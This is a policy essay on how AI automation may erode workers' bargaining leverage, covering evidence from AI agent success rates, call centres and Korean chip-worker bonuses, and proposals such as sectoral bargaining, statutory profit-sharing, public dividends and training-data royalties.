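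OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes some of the most detailed figures on how far AI can replace skilled staff. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its coding agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks, perform in its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents finished, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

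The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that delivers models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the failures were unrelated, the agents would finish both without help only about 20% of the time. An employer relying on them during a strike would therefore still lose a lot of work. An earlier OpenAI report, described by Fortune (2026), found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

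The agents are also expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of them a day. Compute can therefore still cost more than people, although this figure isn't the cost of replacing one researcher, since the heaviest users probably get far more done than they could alone.

Still, the success rate for the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, while many union contracts last four to six years. A union that relies on what AI can't do today could lose most of its leverage before the next round of talks. Workers who expect this should settle early, as New York's printers did, and ask for payments that don't depend on the employer still needing their work.

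Call centres are a good place to look for signs that AI is actually replacing workers, because their work is largely conversation. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* finds that worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the most recent eight.

In the Philippines, by contrast, the outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), although the article describes entry-level jobs as the industry's main challenge. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says in Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that AI is fuelling the industry's expansion.

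Both sets of figures could be right, because the Philippine total includes IT and other office services as well as call centres, and the country may be taking work from richer ones while the worldwide total shrinks. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to replace some of the tasks these workers used to do. A fall of 5.3% in almost three years is gradual for a job that many people expected AI to take over quickly. Neither figure measures r, and a better test would be how many calls a company could still answer if its staff walked out.

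How suddenly workers lose their leverage depends on whether AI is limited by compute or by software. If the limit is compute, Restrepo expects employers to automate gradually, as they can afford it, which gives workers time to move between tasks. If the limit is software, a new program can take over a task as soon as it works, and pay can drop overnight. Before that happens, the last people able to do an essential task may earn a large premium and have a very strong bargaining position, but possibly for only a few months.

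Workers could also demand severance pay for each task that AI takes over. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that this would slow automation by reducing what the employer saves. But dismissed workers also spend less at other firms, and their former employer ignores that loss. Severance alone would fully correct this only if workers won enough to replace all their lost income.

### Work that might stay human

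Physical work could take longer to automate than office work. Moravec's paradox is that seeing, moving and handling things, which people find easy, often take more computing than mathematics, which people find hard. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that if essential physical tasks need enough compute, people could continue doing them for a very long time and keep a share of national income.

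An electrician might then have leverage that an accountant had lost. But accountants who retrained could crowd the physical trades and push down pay, as newcomers did in handloom weaving. This would probably affect trades with long training or limited entry less than warehouse work. Hyundai's plan to put humanoid robots in its factories suggests that some employers expect physical work to become automatable fairly soon.

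Licensing laws protect some jobs by requiring a qualified person to make or approve a decision, but they don't usually set how many people an employer must hire. If AI let one pharmacist check ten times as many prescriptions, employers would need far fewer pharmacists for the same number of patients. The pharmacists who remained could have more leverage, because nobody else could lawfully approve prescriptions. The ILA's rule of one operator per crane protects more jobs than a requirement for human approval would.

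Similarly, an employer that is legally liable for an AI system's mistakes may want a person to check its work, but only while checking costs less than the mistakes. Laws can also change. Korinek and Suh suggest that society might reserve some jobs, such as judging court cases, for people, but that this could become hard to defend if AI proved clearly fairer.

Some customers will want a person to do certain jobs even if a machine could do them. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing even when AI could do everything, if there are enough of these "nostalgic jobs". Restrepo doubts that the preference is so strong. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if an AI one knew them perfectly and never got tired, or keep a sick child from a better AI doctor. His examples are persuasive for medicine, where most people care mainly about getting well, but less so for theatre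 or sport, where people often come to see what another person can do.

A theatre's actors would keep strong leverage over the theatre, which would have nothing to sell without them. They could win a good share of its takings, but the takings would be a tiny part of the economy, and a strike would put little pressure on anyone else. The dockworkers had much more power because so many other businesses needed the cargo they handled.

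Employers also need their workers' help to introduce AI. The notes to the Future of Life podcast's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse with Luke Drago* name tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down, as a barrier to automation. But workers can sell this knowledge only once. After an experienced claims handler has corrected an AI system's decisions for a year, the employer may not need the handler any more. A royalty on the system's later use would suit such workers better than a bonus for training it, for the same reason that a royalty on containers would have benefited the Pacific dockworkers.

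### Chip workers and the profits from AI

AI weakens some workers but has given others great leverage. The South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung Electronics make memory chips that AI data centres need. SK hynix has agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into staff bonuses until 2034. It expects a profit of 250 trillion won in 2026, so the bonus pool would be 25 trillion won. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*, puts this at roughly 700 million won for each of about 35,000 employees. That is around half a million dollars, about 17 times the value of the package Hyundai's workers won the same summer.

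The 2026 dispute was over the form of the bonus rather than its size. In August the two sides agreed on a 6.3% raise and a bonus paid 60% in company shares and 40% in cash. Members of the two production workers' unions rejected the deal by 25 votes (Nam, *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses*, 2026). The company then offered more cash and more choice (Jie, *SK hynix revises bonus deal with more cash, greater choice*, 2026). On 16 September, 57.08% of voters accepted a bonus paid half in cash and half in shares, which ended the year's bargaining without a strike (Nam, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*, 2026).

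Samsung and its union reached a tentative deal on 20 May. It made a special bonus for chip workers permanent and paid it entirely in shares (류, *성과급 갈등, 현금 아닌 자사주로 풀어…삼성전자, 대기업 보상체계 새 기준 던지나*, 2026). By July, unions in other industries were citing the deal in their own demands (South China Morning Post, *South Korean unions push for higher payouts after Samsung’s US$400,000 bonus*, 2026).

The bargaining rule explains these sums fairly well. At the profit SK hynix expects, a day without production would put about 685 billion won at risk, or nearly 20 million won per employee. Even so, the bonus is only a tenth of the profit. That is close to Jäger and colleagues' low estimate of ordinary workers' bargaining weight, though the bonus comes on top of regular wages.

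Few other workers can copy the chip workers. Nam (2026), in *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*, doubts that such bonuses will become the norm even in South Korea. Sharing 25 trillion won can make 35,000 people rich, but 1.9 million Philippine outsourcing workers would get only about 13 million won each, or under $10,000. The chip workers could also lose their leverage if memory became plentiful or AI learned to run the plants. AI researchers are in a similar position, since OpenAI's agents are learning to do their work.

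The shares may be the most useful part of these deals. In Restrepo's end state, nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, and shareholders can receive dividends even if their work is no longer needed. The SK hynix unions preferred cash, which was reasonable because their members' jobs already depended on the company. Shares in a wide range of companies would give those workers similar protection with less risk.

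### If states stop needing workers

Workers who lose leverage over employers could still turn to the government, as the knitters tried to do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may weaken this route too. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments need them for several things:

- Most tax revenue comes from citizens, so a government has reason to keep them healthy, educated and productive. It has less reason if the money comes from AI companies.
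- Soldiers and police can refuse orders or let a government fall. Automated weapons and surveillance would make their cooperation less important.
- Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply the law. AI could replace some of them and make the law harder for citizens to understand or challenge.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare the effect of AI that can do most jobs to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or minerals have little reason to invest in their people. They expect companies to automate junior jobs first and then work upwards, until even exceptional talent no longer gives a person much bargaining power. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago thought the outcome would be settled within one to five years of AI becoming better and cheaper than people at most economic activity.

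The comparison with oil supports a weaker conclusion, because oil wealth makes it easier for a government to ignore its citizens but doesn't force it to. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Countries that already have strong courts and free elections when AI arrives may do much better than countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway's government still depends on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

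*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Strikes, riots or hostile laws could interrupt that progress, particularly in the early years, when AI companies still need builders, power workers and public consent. The Swing rioters delayed threshing machines even though they had no vote.

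Today's workers in democracies can vote whether or not they have a job. Retired people show how much this can matter, since they do little paid work but have successfully defended their pensions in many countries. But they have an advantage that displaced workers might lack, because most people of working age expect to retire and so have their own reasons to protect pensions. If AI displaces most people, the majority would have a similar interest in protecting displaced workers.

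Supporting displaced workers might cost little. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving them a small part of the extra output. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. After twenty years at that rate, output would be about 27 times as large, and replacing everything workers earned at the start would take roughly 2.4% of it. A government could easily afford this, but if it no longer needed workers' labor, only their votes or its own goodwill would make it pay.

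## Proposals to bargain beyond the single employer

Most American workers have never had the leverage of dockworkers or screenwriters, and AI may take it away from those who have it. In 2026 several policy groups proposed letting workers bargain with a whole industry. Other proposals would pay people from profits, public funds or royalties, in some cases whether or not they still had a job.

In October, the Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argued that high union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers during technological change. It recommended sectoral bargaining, which sets terms for a whole industry. In November, the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* asked Congress to remove the federal barrier to state laws on bargaining with several employers over AI. Both think tanks favour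 unions, as do most of the people who have worked out such proposals in detail.

### How a sector-wide agreement would work

One of the most detailed plans is the Center for Labor and Just Economy's *State Sectoral Bargaining Act* (2026), a model law that a Harvard research centre wrote for states to adopt. It has six main steps:

1. A union or other worker organisation asks a state board to recognise a sector, such as all the nursing homes in the state.
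2. Once it has the support of 200 workers or 5% of the sector, whichever is fewer, employers must give it workers' contact details.
3. With 1,000 workers or 25%, whichever is fewer, it can bargain for the sector. Employers take part through associations or individually, and their votes depend on how many people they employ. If none comes forward, the board can appoint one.
4. The two sides must reach some agreement on pay, benefits, jobs that AI removes or changes, surveillance by AI, and the use of AI in hiring, discipline and dismissal.
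5. If they have no deal after six months, either side can have the board order mediation or arbitration. After three more months, either side can ask the board to write the terms itself, which normally requires a majority vote of the workers.
6. Workers vote on any agreement the two sides negotiate. A simple majority of ballots binds every employer in the sector for three to five years.

The state's labour commissioner chairs the board, and the governor appoints the other six members: three from the general public, two with a labour background and one with experience on the employers' side. The board would also provide independent technologists, free of charge, to check claims about AI. Kaiser's unions bargained without a full list of the company's AI tools and would have benefited from that help.

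The agreement binds non-union firms so that an employer who pays the agreed rate doesn't lose business to one who pays less. Nottingham's hosiers had no such protection in 1811. The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Model Sectoral Law User Guide & FAQs* (2026) describes a second route. If an existing union contract covers at least 30% of a sector's workers, or more of them than any other contract, the board can apply that contract's pay and benefit rates to every worker in the sector.

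The protection is weaker on AI than on pay. A firm complies if its wages, benefits and conditions, taken together, are as good as those in the agreement, so a non-union employer could argue that a raise makes up for more surveillance.

### Europe and the rideshare drivers

Supporters of sectoral bargaining point to Europe, where union contracts cover a little under half of workers in Germany and almost all in Belgium and Italy, according to Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*. The Center for American Progress' *4 things to know about sectoral bargaining* cites an OECD finding that coverage is high and stable only in countries where sectoral bargaining predominates. The center estimates that the system would raise the number of Americans with a union contract from 16.5 million to 42.4 million, which is less than a third of employees.

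Industry-wide bargaining does not guarantee rules on AI. Few of the European service unions surveyed in 2024 had such rules, although many of them already bargain this way.

American federal law overrides, or preempts, most state laws on private-sector bargaining. It doesn't cover farm workers, domestic workers or independent contractors, so states have room to legislate for these groups and have begun with rideshare drivers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* compares three state laws.

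| State | Drivers | Support needed to get the list of drivers | Support needed to represent them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts (2024) | 70,000 | 5% | 25% |
| California | 800,000 | 10% | 50% |
| Illinois (2026) | 100,000 | 10% | 30% |

If talks fail in any of these states, either side can ask for mediation and then binding arbitration. Massachusetts certified a drivers' union in May 2026, and the companies now have to bargain with it. By August, a union in California had signed up enough drivers to trigger recognition, according to *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (Block and Sachs, 2026). Block and Sachs direct the Harvard centre and helped write its model law.

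### Standards boards

A standards board brings together representatives of workers, employers and the government to recommend, or occasionally set, minimum terms for an industry. Politicians usually choose the members, and workers don't vote on the result. As the Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025) points out, a state can create a board even for workers covered by federal labour law, because the government approves the standards and nobody has to bargain. *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards*, from PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, proposes that these boards oversee technology as well as pay.

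The boards created so far have had mixed results. Minnesota's board for nursing homes, which has three members each from workers, employers and the state, set a minimum wage of $19 an hour for 2026 and $20.50 for 2027, subject to federal approval. Colorado's board for home and personal care workers recommended a minimum of $25, but the legislature enacted $17. California's Fast Food Council can raise wages every year but never has. As of mid-2026, it had not met since its chair resigned in June 2025, and the governor had not named a successor.

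The results that the Economic Policy Institute lists for these boards are mostly about wages, overtime and training, and none concerns AI. It is easier to write a rule on those subjects than on the design of a scheduling program.

### Changing federal law

The Economic Policy Institute works closely with the labour movement. It published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* on 30 November 2026 with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, and other groups. The brief asks policymakers to strengthen ordinary bargaining through bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. That bill would ban compulsory meetings at which employers argue against a union, fine companies that break labour law, and bring more contractors under its protection. The bill does not include sectoral bargaining.

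An earlier paper, the Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, also suggested that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain about AI. This could matter because the Supreme Court has never settled whether an employer must bargain over the decision to automate. In Britain, the think tank IPPR wants ministers to make employers disclose their use of AI and consult or even negotiate with their staff about it.

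At its 2026 convention, the AFL-CIO endorsed industry-wide bargaining for the first time. Delegates called the PRO Act "the floor, not the ceiling", according to People's World's *AFL-CIO lays out most ambitious union organizing targets ever*.

Union supporters disagree about preemption. Rhinehart (2026), a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, opposes changing it in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*. She points out that preemption also stops Republican-run states from passing anti-union laws, and that those states outnumber the ones Democrats control. She would prefer a federal rule requiring employers to bargain as a group when workers ask, unless the employers can show that this is impossible.

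The Roosevelt Institute's exception is narrower than the change Rhinehart fears, because it covers only AI and related technology. Congress could reduce the risk further by letting states expand workers' federal rights but not weaken them. A hostile state could still do nothing, and an employer could move work there.

Some states have passed "trigger laws", which would let them take over if federal labour law stops working. Federal courts have largely blocked New York's and California's laws while lawsuits continue. Washington's law, passed in March 2026, is legally safer because it applies only if federal law no longer prevents it from doing so or the federal labour board lacks or gives up jurisdiction. A similar bill was pending in Massachusetts in July. Rhinehart says Republicans have repeatedly blocked legislation like the PRO Act.

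### Cost, consent and newcomers

*Guest post by Littler attorney Alex MacDonald on Sectoral Bargaining* makes the employers' case against the Harvard model. MacDonald, whose law firm represents employers, cites an estimate that unionised firms have labour costs about 15% higher on average, and objects that a small group could impose a union on an entire industry. That objection is strong, because Massachusetts required the support of 17,500 drivers, while the model law would have required 1,000, or 1.4% of drivers.

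MacDonald goes too far in claiming that the plan leaves out workers' choice. Workers can't vote on who represents them, but they do vote on the agreement, and the board usually needs their approval before it writes one. But the model sets no minimum turnout, so a few thousand voters could decide the terms for a very large sector.

Binding every firm to the same wage protects employers from domestic competitors that pay less, but it can reduce employment where the wage is too high for local conditions. The economist Tito Boeri and colleagues compared Italy, where sectoral agreements set similar pay across the country, with Germany, where local exceptions are common. They estimated in 2021 that employment in Italy would be about 11% higher under the German system, mostly because firms in the poorer south could afford to hire more workers.

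Employers also worry that months of talks over each job change would slow AI adoption. That is plausible, since strikes are linked to slower automation in Europe's more regulated countries, but a delay could also keep firms from making some poor purchases.

The danger for newcomers may be greater than under ordinary bargaining. German plants with works councils hired fewer people when robots arrived, but a rejected applicant could try a plant without a council. If an agreement made every employer in the industry keep its existing staff, that applicant would have nowhere else in the industry to apply, and people who had never worked in the industry would have had no vote on the agreement.

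### Minimum pay when AI can do the job

Rhinehart's plan still depends on strikes. The law would make employers bargain together, but companies that could run without their workers would have little reason to offer them anything. The Harvard model depends less on strikes because an arbitrator or the board can set terms when talks fail.

Even so, a legal wage does not require firms to hire anyone. In the earlier example, renting enough compute to do a worker's job cost 60 a day. With a sectoral wage of 70, every firm in the industry would save money by renting compute instead. A company with no workers would owe no wages under the agreement, so it could undersell firms that still employed people.

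Rideshare drivers could face this problem early, because driverless taxis compete for the same passengers. Illinois's law adds a surcharge of 20 cents a ride, with 16 cents going to the drivers' union for education and enforcement. A similar charge on driverless rides would keep raising money as drivers lost work, like the container royalty on the docks. To replace drivers' incomes, it would have to be much larger and go to the drivers themselves.

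### Profit shares by law

SK hynix's workers won a tenth of operating profit through bargaining, so their claim could shrink once the company no longer needs them. France requires profit-sharing by law. Companies with at least 50 employees must normally put money into a pool for their staff, using this formula unless they agree on one at least as generous:

pool = ½ × (after-tax profit − 5% of the owners' capital) × (wages ÷ value added)

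Suppose a company makes a profit of €20 million on capital of €100 million, and wages are €30 million of its €60 million in value added. The pool is ½ × (20 − 5) × ½ = €3.75 million. AI then cuts the wage bill to €10 million and raises profit to €35 million. The pool falls to ½ × (35 − 5) × ⅙ = €2.5 million.

The pool shrinks by a third even though profit has risen by three-quarters, because the formula multiplies profit by labour's share of value added, which has fallen. If two-thirds of the staff have gone, those who remain get twice as much each and those who left get nothing. France's rule can therefore still work when workers have lost the power to strike, but it doesn't help those who lose their jobs. Parliament could partly fix this by removing labour's share from the formula and paying former employees for some years.

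### Shares and public dividends

Swedish unions tried to win collective ownership for workers. In 1976 their main federation backed a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner under which large companies would issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to funds that unions controlled. Businesses fought the plan hard. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a centre-right government abolished the funds after winning the 1991 election.

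Alaska's dividend has lasted longer. Since 1976 the state's constitution has required at least a quarter of its mineral royalties to go into an investment fund, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. A child or a retired person gets as much as an oil worker, so people don't need a job or the power to strike to receive it.

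The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, during a budget crisis. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year, so the dividend must compete with schools and roads for money in each annual budget.

A national version paying $1,000 a year to 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year, and a fund that paid out 5% a year would have to hold $6.8 trillion to cover it. The government could build up the fund by buying shares or by taxing AI companies in shares instead of cash. Even then, $1,000 a year would supplement wages but come nowhere near replacing them.

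### Royalties for training data

Creative workers could be paid for AI training much as performers are paid by online and satellite radio in the United States. Since 1995 federal law has given performers and record companies a right to payment when digital services play their recordings. Many of these services can play recordings without permission if they pay a rate that federal judges set. A non-profit, SoundExchange, collects the money and has recently distributed around $1 billion a year.

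The law also sets how the royalty is divided. From each $1 million, the owner of the recording gets $500,000, the featured performers get $450,000 and a fund for backing musicians and singers gets $50,000. Screenwriters would need a similar rule for AI training, because the studios that own their scripts could otherwise keep the whole fee. Unlike the musicians' fund of the 1940s, which depended on the threat of another recording ban, the recording royalty continues for as long as the law does.

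Royalties would give each person a substantial sum only if few people shared them. If an AI company with revenue of $100 billion paid out 5% of it, a million writers, artists and musicians would get $5,000 each. If the same money were shared among all Americans, as payment for everything they have ever posted online, each would get less than $15.

A charge on AI revenue would also be a more lasting source of income than a fee for each new work, because a company that has already trained on a million novels may not need another but will still have paying customers.

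### Who would vote for it

| Arrangement | What it rests on | If workers can't stop production | Political support needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group bargaining on demand | Strikes | Employers must talk but can concede little | Congress |
| Sectoral agreement with imposed terms | Law | Minimum pay survives, but jobs may not | States for workers outside federal law, Congress for most others |
| Standards board | Law | Minimum pay survives, but jobs may not | A governor and legislature that keep the board working |
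| Negotiated profit share | Strikes | Vulnerable when the contract ends | None |
| Profit share by law | Law | Pays people who still have jobs | A national legislature |
| Public fund | Ownership | Pays everyone | A majority to build it, and another each year to protect the dividend |
| Training royalty by law | Copyright law | Pays people whose work AI uses | Congress, probably against AI companies |

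A public dividend has the widest natural support because every voter receives it. A training royalty helps far fewer people, though writers and musicians are good at attracting attention. When Congress created the digital music royalty in 1995, it exempted ordinary AM and FM broadcasts, whose owners had for decades opposed paying performers. AI companies could seek a similar exemption.

Even laws that work without strikes may need unions to last. The Economic Policy Institute warns that gains from sectoral schemes can disappear quickly when unions lose members and political influence. Workers covered by a sectoral agreement get its benefits without joining a union, so the agreement could weaken the unions that defend it. Illinois's 16 cents a ride is one answer, because it gives the union income even from drivers who never pay dues.
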